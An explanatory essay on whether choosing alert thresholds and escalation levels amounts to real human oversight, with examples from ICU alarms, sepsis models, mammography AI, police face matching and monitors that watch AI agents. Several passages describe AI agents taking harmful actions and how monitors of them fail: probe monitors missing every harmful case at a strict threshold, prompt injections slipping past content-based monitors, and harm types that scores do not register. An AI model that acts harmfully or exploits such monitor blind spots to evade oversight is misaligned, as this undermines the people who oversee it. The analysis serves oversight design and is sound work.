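# Is setting alert thresholds real oversight of an AI system?

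## What is left for people when detectors do the watching?

A detector is an automated system that scores each case it examines by how likely it is to be a problem. Hospitals use detectors to watch patients' vital signs, armed forces to tell hostile aircraft from friendly ones, online platforms to find posts that break their rules, and AI developers to watch AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In most of these settings nobody could look at every case, so people instead choose how high a score must be to raise an alert and who receives which alert. Engineers, regulators and philosophers disagree about whether this counts as overseeing the system or only configuring it.

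### From heartbeat to alert

In March 2013, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) recorded everything that the bedside monitors in the hospital's five adult intensive care units produced over 31 days, covering 77 beds and 461 patients. Two papers on these recordings describe the monitors in enough detail to trace an alert from the patient's chest to the nurse: *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) and *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* (Fidler, Pelter and colleagues, 2017).

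Five electrodes on the torso pick up the heart's electrical activity, and the monitor turns their signals into seven tracings, called leads. Software finds the sharp spike that each beat leaves in the tracing and calculates a heart rate every two seconds. The monitor uses this rate as the score and compares it with two thresholds, 50 and 130 beats per minute. A threshold is the score beyond which a detector raises an alert or acts. Heart rate needs two because a heart can beat dangerously slowly or dangerously fast. If the rate stays outside the limits for a few seconds, the monitor beeps twice and records a message such as "HR 39 < 50". One alert with that message lasted almost three and a half minutes, and another, "HR 181 > 130", lasted four seconds. The nurse who hears the beeps is the responder, the person who receives an alert and decides what to do about it. The nurse may examine the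 patient, press a loose electrode back into place, call a doctor, or carry on with something else.

Other people had made decisions that shaped the alert long before it sounded. The manufacturer chose how to compute the rate and shipped the monitor with limits of 50 and 150. The hospital lowered the upper limit to 130, so a rate of 140 now set off an alert. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* lists a default upper limit of 120 for a different intensive care unit. A patient with a steady rate of 125 would have set off alerts in that unit but not at UCSF.

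Units also adjust settings other than limits. The same unit had earlier lengthened the delay before its low-oxygen alert sounds from 10 seconds to 15, which spares the nurse alerts for the briefest dips. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* reports that another unit switched off ten kinds of alert and tone, chose different measurements as the source for some of the others, and turned the volume of one class of alarm down from 5 to 3.

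Someone also has to decide how urgently to signal each problem, and to whom. An escalation level is a rule for who or what handles an alert of a given severity. The UCSF monitors had four: crisis (three repeating beeps), warning (two beeps), advisory (one beep) and message (silent text on the screen). The hospital changed some of the manufacturer's rankings. It moved short runs of abnormal beats from the heart's lower chambers down from crisis to advisory, and it moved atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, up from message to advisory. A single measurement can also have several thresholds, each with its own level. Fidler and colleagues sketch a scheme in which a heart rate below 50 triggers one beep, below 43 two beeps, and below 35 three beeps that repeat until staff silence them.

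Bedside staff make the last decisions before an alert, within bounds set by others. UCSF nurses could change both heart-rate limits for their own patient, and hospital policy told them to review the settings at each handover. The limits went back to 50 and 130 when a new patient took the bed. Nurses could not set the heart-rate alert to silent, and only the biomedical engineers could change its volume. *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors* reports that clinicians using Philips monitors must also select the leads from which the machine computes the heart rate, and that a few settings can be changed only by the company's representative.

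Who chooses the thresholds and escalation levels depends on the patient. Of the 337 patients who set off at least one heart-rate alert, staff adjusted the limits for 172. The other 165 spent their whole stay with limits that the institution had chosen before it knew anything about them. From January 2026, the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) require the American hospitals it accredits to have a written policy on who may set the parameters of the most important alarms, change them or turn them off. At the University of Texas Medical Branch, for example, *Patient Care Alarm Systems* lets service personnel alter a default only on a physician's order, while the professional at the bedside may adjust limits for the individual patient.

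A detector can be right or wrong both when it alerts and when it stays silent. A hit is a problem that the detector flags, as when a monitor beeps because the heart of a patient in trouble has slowed to 39. A false alarm is a harmless case that it flags. Drew and colleagues point out that brushing one's teeth can cause one, because the movement disturbs the electrical signal. A miss is a problem that the detector does not flag. Fidler and colleagues show how a single limit can produce both errors. A drop from 51 to 49 crosses the lower limit but probably doesn't matter, while a sudden drop from 90 to 51 doesn't cross it but probably means that something has happened to the patient. Raising the limit to 52 would catch the second patient but produce more alerts about people like the first. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off in exact terms. Needless alerts waste nurses' effort,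 and nurses who hear too many of them come to answer all alerts more slowly or weakly, a condition known as alarm fatigue.

### In the loop, on the loop, over the loop

The nurse at UCSF did case review, but only on cases the monitor had flagged. Nobody was assigned to review the hours in which the rate stayed between 50 and 130, so the only human contribution to monitoring those hours was setting the threshold.

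Writers on AI usually classify human oversight by the person's role, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common version. A human in the loop approves each decision. A human on the loop watches the system and intervenes in exceptions. A human over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance rather than individual cases. A person who only sets parameters is over the loop if a review of performance follows, and otherwise falls outside the scheme.

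Labels such as "over the loop" are not enough to show how much control a person has over an AI system. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, published in 2020 by Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as the same thing. Its standard example is a driver who changes a satellite navigation route on meeting congestion. It gives the same label to part of the work at Suade Labs, a firm that sells software for financial regulation, where the model is tuned towards false positives or false negatives according to customers' preferences. This is effectively threshold-setting, and the person doing it, unlike the driver, does not need to see the situation in which the system is being used. The framework classes Suade's software itself as "in the loop", because human experts must interpret its results and a wrong recommendation could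 be costly for customers. It classes the ride-hailing company Grab as "out of the loop", which it defines as having no human oversight over the execution of decisions. Grab makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute, far too many for people to review, but its staff keep checking how the model performs.

Interest in the third position has grown with the use of AI systems to monitor other AI systems. SiliconANGLE (2026), a trade publication, recommends this position, in which people define the rules and thresholds, design the escalation paths and answer for the outcome, but no longer review outputs one by one. It compares the arrangement to internal audit and security operations, where people already work this way on a large scale.

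### What a supervisor does

Engineers were studying people in this position decades before the current wave of AI, and they called the work supervisory control. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop of nine specialists, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) describe one or more people giving a computer its starting conditions, adjusting it from time to time and receiving information from it, while the computer runs the process through its own sensors and actuators. The arrangement is modeled on a boss who gives staff general directives and receives summaries from them. Sheridan and Hennessy assume that the supervisor of a complex process cannot be aware of everything happening in it, so they call for systems that alert the supervisor to conditions needing attention, and detectors with thresholds are one way to do this.

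The supervisor's work is a cycle of five steps. The right-hand column below applies them to someone who only chooses thresholds and escalation levels.

| Step | What the supervisor does | What the threshold-setter keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Decides what the computer should do, and when it should stop | Decides which kinds of case deserve an alert |
| Instructing | Programs the plan into the computer | Enters the thresholds and escalation levels |
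| Monitoring | Watches the automatic operation and adjusts set points | Adjusts the set points; the detector does the watching |
| Intervening | Breaks into the process to stop it or take over | Nothing; this falls to the responder, if there is one |
| Learning | Uses experience to plan better | Keeps this only if results come back |

The third row matters most. A set point is the value an automatic controller aims for or acts at, like the temperature on a thermostat, and an alarm limit is similar. Sheridan and Hennessy count adjusting set points as part of monitoring, in the innermost loop of the cycle, where feedback arrives with little or no delay. Their operator watches a gauge, turns a knob and sees the gauge move. A nurse who widens the limits for the patient in front of her still works this way, and she keeps the other four steps as well. The people who picked 130 for all 77 beds could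 set the limit but had no such immediate feedback. They would learn its effect only if somebody later counted the alerts, or if a patient came to harm and an investigation followed.

In a later list, on the website of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), Sheridan adds a step between monitoring and intervening, which is diagnosing problems when they occur. Diagnosis depends on the details of the particular case, and a person who sets rules for all cases does not normally see those details. How much supervision a person who sets thresholds still provides therefore depends less on the threshold setting than on what else that person can see and do.

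### The systemic layer

Supervisory control describes a job without specifying when that job counts as oversight, and for a long time writers on AI used the word "oversight" without defining it. In 2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany to work out a common definition. The resulting paper, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Under this definition, one or more people must monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. The work may be shared and may rely on technical aids. Oversight is effective to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

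They divide this work into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. Systemic oversight follows the system over many cases and, to prevent future harm, recalibrates, redesigns or retrains it, or changes the task, staff or organisation around it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. For example, after reviewing patient reports, a hospital's compliance officer might order a model to be retrained. On the heart ward, a nurse who recognises that toothbrushing set off an alert and disregards it works in the first layer, a hospital committee that reviews the default limits works in the second, and an accreditor who asks to see the alarm policy works in the third.

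Most threshold-setting belongs in the systemic layer, and two of the worked examples in Gaube and colleagues support this. In the first, insulin pumps adjust the dose automatically, even while the patient sleeps. Clinicians review the accumulated data every quarter and change the underlying settings. Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly tuned parameter can give a patient too much or too little insulin for months. In the second, senior radiologists and safety staff look at alert rates and at clusters of cases in which doctors overrode an AI reader of head scans, and then recalibrate the model or redesign its alerts. The boundary between layers is not sharp, because the pump's user may also set a temporary target for the day, which is parameter-setting in real time.

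In *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Salgado-Criado (2025) expects companies that deploy AI in Europe to face similar work. They will have to choose control variables (such as a measure of whether a system treats demographic groups alike), define an acceptable range for each, and reassess the ranges as they gain experience.

Oversight in the systemic layer is defined as both monitoring and intervening, and changing a threshold is only intervening. A limit that someone sets once and never revisits therefore fits the definition poorly. However, Gaube and colleagues allow that groups of interacting AI agents may move beyond the reach of real-time oversight and may also need "anticipatory oversight", meaning guardrails that people put in place before deployment. Lawyers and ethicists have separate tests for what makes an intervention effective and what the law requires of it.

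Some people see setting thresholds as a way to make rules that govern many decisions at once. *A 'human in the loop' isn't enough* (2026), a Straits Times opinion piece by Roy Ka-Wei Lee and Brian Lim, argues that an employee who can genuinely review 10 AI decisions a day cannot review 10,000, and that people should instead set, test and revise the boundaries within which the system acts. Others object that a person who only adjusts thresholds doesn't see the individual cases. They can cite a primer about AI agents featured by the Social Science Research Council, which holds that intervention is meaningful only when people have enough knowledge, visibility and control to act before small errors become serious failures.

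## What does moving a threshold change?

Moving a threshold changes which cases raise an alert, but not how well the detector tells problems from harmless cases. Signal detection theory measures the two separately, so whoever sets the threshold can work out what each move gains and loses. The theory dates from the 1950s, when mathematicians and engineers were studying signals sent over noisy channels. Psychologists then applied it to experiments on perception, and Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* lists baggage screening and the reading of medical images among its later uses.

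### Two groups of scores

Suppose a company's AI agents take 100,000 actions a day and 100 of these are harmful, such as deleting files the user wanted to keep. A detector scores every action. Scores vary within each group, because some harmless actions look odd and some harmful ones look routine. The standard form of the theory assumes the scores in each group follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) and the two curves are equally wide. We can measure scores in standard deviations from the average harmless score, so about two-thirds of harmless scores lie between −1 and 1. In this example, the average harmful score is 2.

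The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is the detector's discrimination, written d′ ("d prime"). If d′ were 0, the two curves would coincide and the score would carry no information. Here d′ is 2, and the curves still overlap a good deal, so any threshold leaves some cases on the wrong side.

With the threshold at 2, the detector catches 50 of the 100 harmful actions. Only 2.3% of the harmless actions score above 2, but there are 99,900 of them, so it also raises about 2,270 false alarms. The table shows the results with the threshold one step lower and one step higher.

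| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 16 | 15,850 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 2,270 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 16 | 84 | 135 | 11% |

As the threshold falls, each additional harmful action caught brings more false alarms. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 catches 34 more harmful actions, with about 63 extra false alarms for each. Lowering it from 2 to 1 catches another 34, with about 400 extra false alarms for each.

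### The curve of hits against false alarms

Each threshold gives a hit rate and a false alarm rate, such as 50% and 2.3%. Plotting these pairs for every possible threshold produces a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. The person setting the threshold can choose only among the points on this curve.

Getting a better curve requires a better detector. If d′ were 3 instead of 2, a threshold of 3 would give 50 hits and 135 false alarms, whereas the original detector produces 2,270 false alarms for the same number of hits. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues note in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* that users can easily shift a threshold but can do little to improve discrimination, which usually depends on the technology.

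Developers often summarise a detector by the area under its ROC curve. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen problem scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For bell curves, a d′ of 2 corresponds to an area of 0.92 and a d′ of 3 to 0.98. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculate d′ from a single pair of rates by converting the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into positions on a standard bell curve and subtracting the second from the first. In the example, 84% becomes 1 and 15.9% becomes −1, so d′ is 2.

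A detector can have a large area and still perform poorly at the thresholds people would use. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors that read a language model's internal activity while it works as an agent. One monitor had an area of 0.92, the same as the detector in the example. When Gao set its threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did something harmful. Bell curves with the same area would predict a hit rate of 64% at that false-alarm rate.

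Part of the gap comes from the way Gao counted. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and an alert on any harmless attempt counted against the 5%, which forces the threshold up. If errors on the ten attempts were independent, bell curves would still predict that the monitor catches more than a quarter of harmful attempts. The sample was also small, just short of Gao's preset minimum of 40 cases. Even so, zero out of 38 is a reason not to take the bell curves for granted. The area is an average over all thresholds, including many that would produce more alerts than any reviewer could handle. It reveals little about the scores that matter most for a strict threshold, which lie far out in the tail of the harmless curve.

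### Why most alerts can be false

The last column of the table gives the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are real problems. At a threshold of 2 it is 2.2%, even though the detector catches half of the harmful actions and wrongly flags only 2.3% of the harmless ones. This is because the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful, is 1 in 1,000 here, so false alerts far outnumber real ones.

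If the agents improved and took only 10 harmful actions a day, the same detector and threshold would give 5 hits and still about 2,270 false alarms, so the predictive value would drop to 0.2%. Real base rates may well be this low. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its own coding agents over five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, according to SecurityBrief, a trade publication. Many of those came from staff deliberately testing the agents.

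Computer security faced this problem long before AI agents. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two break-in attempts, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. If a detector catches both attempts but also raises 100 false alarms a day, only 2 of its 102 alerts are real. For about two-thirds of alerts to be real, the detector would have to miss nothing and have a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. With a more believable hit rate of 70%, the share falls to 58%. Axelsson had to assume these inputs because hardly anyone had measured how often intrusions happen. But the conclusion that false alarms limit such a detector more than misses do holds for any problem this rare.

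It also holds, to a lesser degree, for more common problems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covers almost 32,000 hospital stays. Patients developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in 3.3% of them. At the hospital's chosen threshold, the model caught 62% of the stays with sepsis and wrongly flagged 12.4% of the others, which gives a d′ of about 1.5. The model is a weaker detector than the one in the example, yet 14.5% of its alerts were real because sepsis was 33 times as common as the harmful actions in that example. Staff still received about six false alerts for every true one.

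How often false alarms occur also depends on whether one counts by action or by task. An agent may take dozens of actions in a single task, and the detector can wrongly flag any of them. Gao calculates that with a false-alarm rate of 5% per action and independent errors, a harmless task of ten actions has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. For twenty actions, the chance is 64%. In the example, a threshold of 2 wrongly flags 2.3% of actions. If those actions came in tasks of twenty, a detector that paused the agent at every alert would interrupt 37% of the harmless tasks.

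### The best threshold

Whether 34 more hits are worth 13,580 more false alarms depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Once someone has put values on the outcomes, they can calculate the best threshold.

Take an action with a particular score, and let q be the probability that an action with this score is harmful. If the detector raises an alert, the result is a hit with probability q and a false alarm otherwise, so the alert is worth q × V_hit + (1 − q) × V_FA on average. If it stays silent, the result is a miss or a correct rejection (a harmless case that rightly raises no alert), and silence is worth q × V_miss + (1 − q) × V_CR. The alert is the better choice when

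q / (1 − q) > (V_CR − V_FA) / (V_hit − V_miss)

The left-hand side is the odds that the action is harmful, given its score. Bayes' theorem splits these odds into two parts. One is the odds before anybody looked at the score, p / (1 − p), where p is the base rate. The other is the likelihood ratio, the height of the harmful curve at that score divided by the height of the harmless curve. Moving the base rate to the right-hand side leaves the likelihood ratio alone on the left, and the value it has to exceed is β* ("beta star"):

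β* = ((1 − p) / p) × (V_CR − V_FA) / (V_hit − V_miss)

- p is the base rate.
- V_hit, V_miss, V_FA and V_CR are the values of a hit, a miss, a false alarm and a correct rejection, in any common unit. The values of errors are usually negative.
- V_CR − V_FA is therefore what it costs to raise an alert about a harmless case instead of leaving it alone.
- V_hit − V_miss is what it costs to overlook a problem instead of catching it.

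Landy also shows how to turn β* into a position on the score scale. When the harmless scores centre on 0, the best threshold is d′/2 + ln(β*)/d′, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. The base rate contributes a factor of 999 and the relative harm of the two errors contributes a factor of 1/1,000, so β* is almost exactly 1. Its logarithm is almost 0, and the best threshold is 1. Adding up the harm at different thresholds confirms this. At a threshold of 1, the 16 misses and 15,850 false alarms are together as bad as about 31,700 false alarms. The total is about 52,300 at a threshold of 2 and about 52,200 at a threshold of 0.

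The two factors in the formula often conflict. Landy gives the example of airport baggage screeners, who very rarely meet a bomb, which favours a high threshold, but for whom missing one would be a disaster, which favours a low one. Ignoring either factor gives absurd results. Someone who wanted only to maximise correct decisions would treat a miss and a false alarm as equally bad and set the threshold at about 4.5, where the detector is right about 99.9% of actions but catches fewer than one of the 100 harmful ones. Someone who treated a miss as 1,000 times worse than a false alarm but ignored how rare harm is would choose about −2.5 and raise alerts on 99% of the agents' actions. Botzer and colleagues list both shortcuts among the rules that people might follow instead of the full formula, and experiments have compared such rules with the settings people choose.

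### When staff numbers set the threshold

A threshold of 1 would produce nearly 16,000 alerts a day. Few organisations could read that many, and many set their threshold by starting from the number they can read. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) evaluate monitors in a similar way in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They assume that a monitor's operator can handle only a fixed rate of false alarms, and compare how much misuse different monitors catch within that limit.

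If the company's staff can review about 270 alerts a day, the threshold has to be about 2.8. The detector then catches 21 of the 100 harmful actions and raises about 250 false alarms. The likelihood ratio at a score of 2.8 is about 37, and running the formula backwards, 999 divided by 37 is 27. This threshold is the best choice only for someone who thinks a miss is about 27 times as bad as a false alarm. For a threshold of 2, a miss would have to be 135 times as bad, and for a threshold of 3, 18 times as bad.

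The staff may believe that a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, not 27, but lack the people to act on that belief. The gap between the two numbers still shows what more reviewers would achieve. Lowering the threshold from 2.8 to 2.7 brings three more hits and about 91 more false alarms, or about 30 per hit. For anyone who really values a hit at 1,000 false alarms, that trade is clearly worthwhile, and the company should be hiring reviewers. Singh, Shah and Vickers, in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, provide a method for calculating a medical model's benefit when resources are limited, after subtracting the harm from acting on false positives.

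Engineers have automated the calculation of a threshold from the number of alerts people can review. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) describes a computer network whose 2,492 detectors produced more than 1.5 million scores. The operators could review one alert a minute. A fixed threshold based on that limit produced 0.64 alerts a minute. A threshold that the software recalculated every minute from current data produced 0.43 and spread them more evenly. But keeping the number of alerts constant requires a stricter threshold when traffic rises, and traffic on this network nearly doubled during the attacks.

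The same workload can also provide very different amounts of protection. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* tests a model that uses the first six hours of an intensive care stay to predict who will die within 30 days. When staff could review 10% of patients, the model identified 52% of the deaths in one collection of hospital records and 34% in another. To identify 90% of the deaths, it had to flag 37% of patients in the first collection and 75% in the second, which would make the alerts nearly useless.

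Some hospitals therefore show clinicians the consequences of each threshold before they choose one. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a programme that gives the clinical team a table much like the one above, with the number of alerts, the predictive value and the hit rate at several thresholds. The *Roadmap* also mentions choosing a threshold that gives a certain number of alerts per real problem, such as two or three. That may be sensible for a common condition. For the agents in the example, three alerts per real problem would require a threshold of about 3.8, and the detector would catch fewer than four of the 100 harmful actions.

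### What no setting can do

With 270 alerts to review, the company catches 21 harmful actions. With a detector whose d′ is 3, the same reviewers would catch about 56 with the same workload. No threshold on the original detector comes close to that without thousands more false alarms. Better discrimination requires new information or more analysis. For example, Anthropic's filter for its coding agent's actions runs a quick first check, then a slower one that reasons about whatever the first flagged. The error rates in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* imply a d′ of about 2.9 for the first check and 3.6 for the two together, although the miss rates are based on only 52 harmful actions.

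A person can supply the extra information too, but often adds little. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best possible result when a person judges every case and also receives the detector's alerts. If the detector's d′ is 2, a person with a d′ of 1 raises the combined d′ to only 2.06, while a person with a d′ of 2 raises it to about 2.6. These figures assume that the person and the detector rely on independent information and that the person gives the alerts exactly the right weight. Someone who trusts a poor detector too much can do worse than they would without it.

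A threshold also cannot detect a kind of harm that the score does not register. Suppose that 20 of the 100 harmful actions are of a type the developers never thought of, and that the detector scores them just like harmless ones. At a threshold of 2, it flags 2.3% of them, or less than one a day. Catching half of them would require lowering the threshold to 0, where half of all harmless actions, almost 50,000, would also raise alerts. Pramod and colleagues found a real case of this in prompt injection attacks, where a malicious instruction reaches an agent inside something it reads, such as an email. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation instead of the agent's actions performed barely better than chance on these attacks. A detector that is excellent for one danger can therefore be useless for another, and nobody can tell this from its threshold.

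A threshold that was right when someone chose it can also become wrong even if nobody changes it. If one miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms and harmful actions fall from 100 a day to 10, the best threshold rises from 1 to about 2.15. If harmful actions rise to 1,000 a day instead, it falls below 0. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) followed a sepsis model through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic with its threshold fixed at 6. Three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, the model raised 953 alerts a day for about 10,200 patients. Three weeks after, it raised 1,363 a day for about 6,600. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average.

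Wong and colleagues did not check how many of the additional alerts were correct, and many may have been. If sepsis really had become more common, the formula would have recommended a lower threshold. But overstretched nurses could handle fewer alerts, which calls for a higher threshold. The University of Michigan, one of the four health systems involved, paused the alerts after its nurses complained that there were too many.

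The scores can also shift. If a new version of the company's agents worked in a slightly more unusual style and every score rose by half a standard deviation, d′ would still be 2, but a threshold of 2.8 would give about 1,100 alerts a day instead of 270. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a 2023 test of Google's mammography system at two London screening services, in which the system didn't affect anyone's care. The researchers had set the threshold using images from 2016. The area under the ROC curve was 0.98 on both the old and new images, but the system would have called back 11.3% of women for further tests at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader called back 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and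 the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

A change of equipment can also change how many women the system calls back. In the older images, Kelly and colleagues found that it called back 6.3% of women scanned on one model and 10.9% of those scanned on its newer replacement. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) looked for differences between British machines, because software trained on images processed one way may work less well on images processed another way.

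Choosing a new threshold after such a change takes data that may not exist yet. In Gao's experiments, thresholds meant to hold false alarms to 10% produced 18.7% and 20% on new cases. Gao calculates that being 95% confident of a false-alarm rate below 5% takes scores from at least 59 independent harmless cases of the kind the detector will score in use. The company with 270 alerts a day can tolerate a rate of only about 0.25%, so by the same calculation it needs about 1,200 cases. Cases from the old version of its agents count towards that number only if the new version's scores follow the same distribution.

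## What judgement goes into choosing a threshold?

Good test data can show how many hits and false alarms each threshold would produce, but someone still has to decide how many false alarms a hit is worth. Doctors make the same decision whenever they treat a patient without a certain diagnosis. Two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, found a short formula for it.

### How sure is sure enough?

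Suppose a patient has a disease with probability p. If the patient really has it, treatment brings a benefit B compared with doing nothing. If not, treatment brings a cost C, such as side effects. On average, treating gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × C, so it is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > C / (C + B)

When the benefit equals the cost, the doctor should treat if the disease is more likely than not. When the benefit is nine times the cost, a 10% probability is enough. We can also use the formula to infer the ratio of B to C from the probability at which a doctor treats. A doctor who treats at 1% behaves as if B were 99 times C, or as if missing one patient with the disease were as bad as treating 99 who don't have it. This is the β* rule in different units. Here p is the probability after the doctor has looked at the evidence, so it already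 includes the base rate.

Pauker and Kassirer published the rule in 1975. Their 1980 paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, extended it to cases where the doctor can order a test first, which produces two thresholds instead of one. Suppose a test for the disease with a treatment threshold of 10% detects 90% of patients who have it, wrongly flags 10% of those who don't, and does a tenth as much harm as an unnecessary treatment. The doctor should then do nothing below a probability of about 2.4%, test between that and about 44%, and treat without testing above that.

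A human reviewer is also a test in this sense, because review takes time and is sometimes wrong. The same calculation can therefore set escalation levels for a detector, so that nobody looks at the lowest scores, a person reviews the middle ones, and the system acts alone on the highest. The middle band should be narrower when the reviewer is slower or less accurate.

Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, holds that decision analysis can help people find the threshold that suits a particular situation and purpose. The right threshold depends on the purpose even when the evidence is the same. A blood bank should discard a donation on weak evidence of HIV, because a false positive wastes half a litre of blood while a miss could infect a patient. A clinic should require much stronger evidence before telling someone that they have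 HIV.

Evidence rarely settles a question completely, so how much evidence to demand depends partly on how bad it would be to get the answer wrong. Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) suggest using signal detection theory to work out how far these value judgements should move a threshold, and point out that this requires knowing the base rate. Engineers can measure the base rate, but they have no special authority on how bad each error would be.

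### Chosen and inherited thresholds

Anyone can run the formula backwards on a threshold to find the exchange of misses for false alarms it implies, even if nobody thought about the threshold. A hospital that leaves a monitor's upper heart-rate limit at the manufacturer's 150 accepts such an exchange, perhaps without considering it. The manufacturer can't have considered it for this particular hospital, because the right exchange depends on how sick the patients are and what else the nurses have to do. Staffing limits can determine a threshold in much the same way, as they did at the company that could review only 270 alerts a day.

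The easiest way to tell how someone chose a threshold is to ask what would make them change it. If they based it on values, they should change it when they learn that misses do more harm than they thought, or that the problem has become more common. A vendor's default changes when the vendor issues an update, and a threshold based on staffing changes when staff numbers do.

An inherited threshold can still be good. The manufacturer may have tested its monitor on far more patients than the hospital will ever see, and a committee that studies the default and decides to keep it has exercised judgement. Staffing is also a real constraint, because a ward gains nothing from alerts that nobody can answer. But the people responsible can only object to the trade-off a threshold implies if they have worked out what it is.

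### Making a rule or judging a case

Setting a threshold is more like writing a law than judging a defendant, because the cases have not happened yet. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of law, compares two kinds of law that differ in when their content is decided. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, because the legislature decides beforehand what it forbids. A ban on driving at an "excessive" speed is a standard, because a court decides what counts as excessive after somebody has driven. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to apply because every driver and every court has to work out the answer again. A rule is therefore better when similar cases come up often, as they do for almost any automated detector.

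Rules can draw fine distinctions, though people often complain that they are crude, punishing some harmless conduct and letting some harmful conduct through. In a later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), Kaplow separates how finely a law distinguishes between cases from when it gets its content. A legislature could write different speed limits for rain, fog and darkness, and they would still be rules. A detector's score can combine hundreds of measurements, so a single threshold on it may draw finer distinctions than most rules that people write by hand. But the threshold can't take account of a fact that nobody gave the detector.

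A single choice of threshold applies to every case, including those at three in the morning. It also gives the same result for equal scores, whereas two nurses may disagree about the same patient, and one nurse may judge differently at the end of a long shift. Because the threshold is set in advance, people who know what it is can argue about it before it harms anyone.

Someone who sets a threshold gives up the particular facts about each case. A nurse who knows that her patient runs marathons won't worry about a resting heart rate of 48. A person looking at a case may also notice a kind of problem that the rule's makers never imagined. Mercy is lost too, and that loss is the hardest to measure. A moderator might leave up a furious comment that breaks the platform's rules because the writer's brother died that morning, but an automatic filter will remove it if its score is high enough.

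How much of this judgement remains depends on what an alert triggers. A person can still judge the flagged cases if the alerts go to them, but when the system acts by itself, nobody reviews a case unless someone complains. British police officers are supposed to look at every match their facial recognition software returns, whereas Meta's filters remove many posts that no employee has seen. Both the police and Meta have moved their thresholds in one direction and later in the other.

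### The police search

When British police have a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, they can compare it with about 19 million custody photographs. Software scores how alike the faces are and lists the photographs that score above a match threshold. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software.

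The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, ran those tests with 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody photographs. Some searches used a picture of a volunteer who was in the test database, and others used a picture of one who was not. The table gives results from the laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). A correct match means the software listed the right person, and a false match means it listed somebody when the volunteer was not in the database.

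| Match threshold | Correct matches | False matches, all searches | False matches, black women | False matches, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

A single threshold produces a different trade-off for each group. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for black women who are in the database and 1,000 for black women who are not. Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 finds the right woman in 14 more searches and lists a wrong person in 87 more, about six extra false matches for each extra correct one. For white women, the same change finds the right woman in 18 more searches and lists a wrong person in about one more. Making the trade-offs equal would require a separate threshold for each group, so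 the same score would count differently depending on a person's race and sex.

Raising the threshold for everyone doesn't remove every inequality. At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software found 99% of the Asian men it should have found and only 83% of the black men. Someone therefore has to decide whether it matters more that innocent people from some groups end up on lists, or that suspects from some groups are easier to find.

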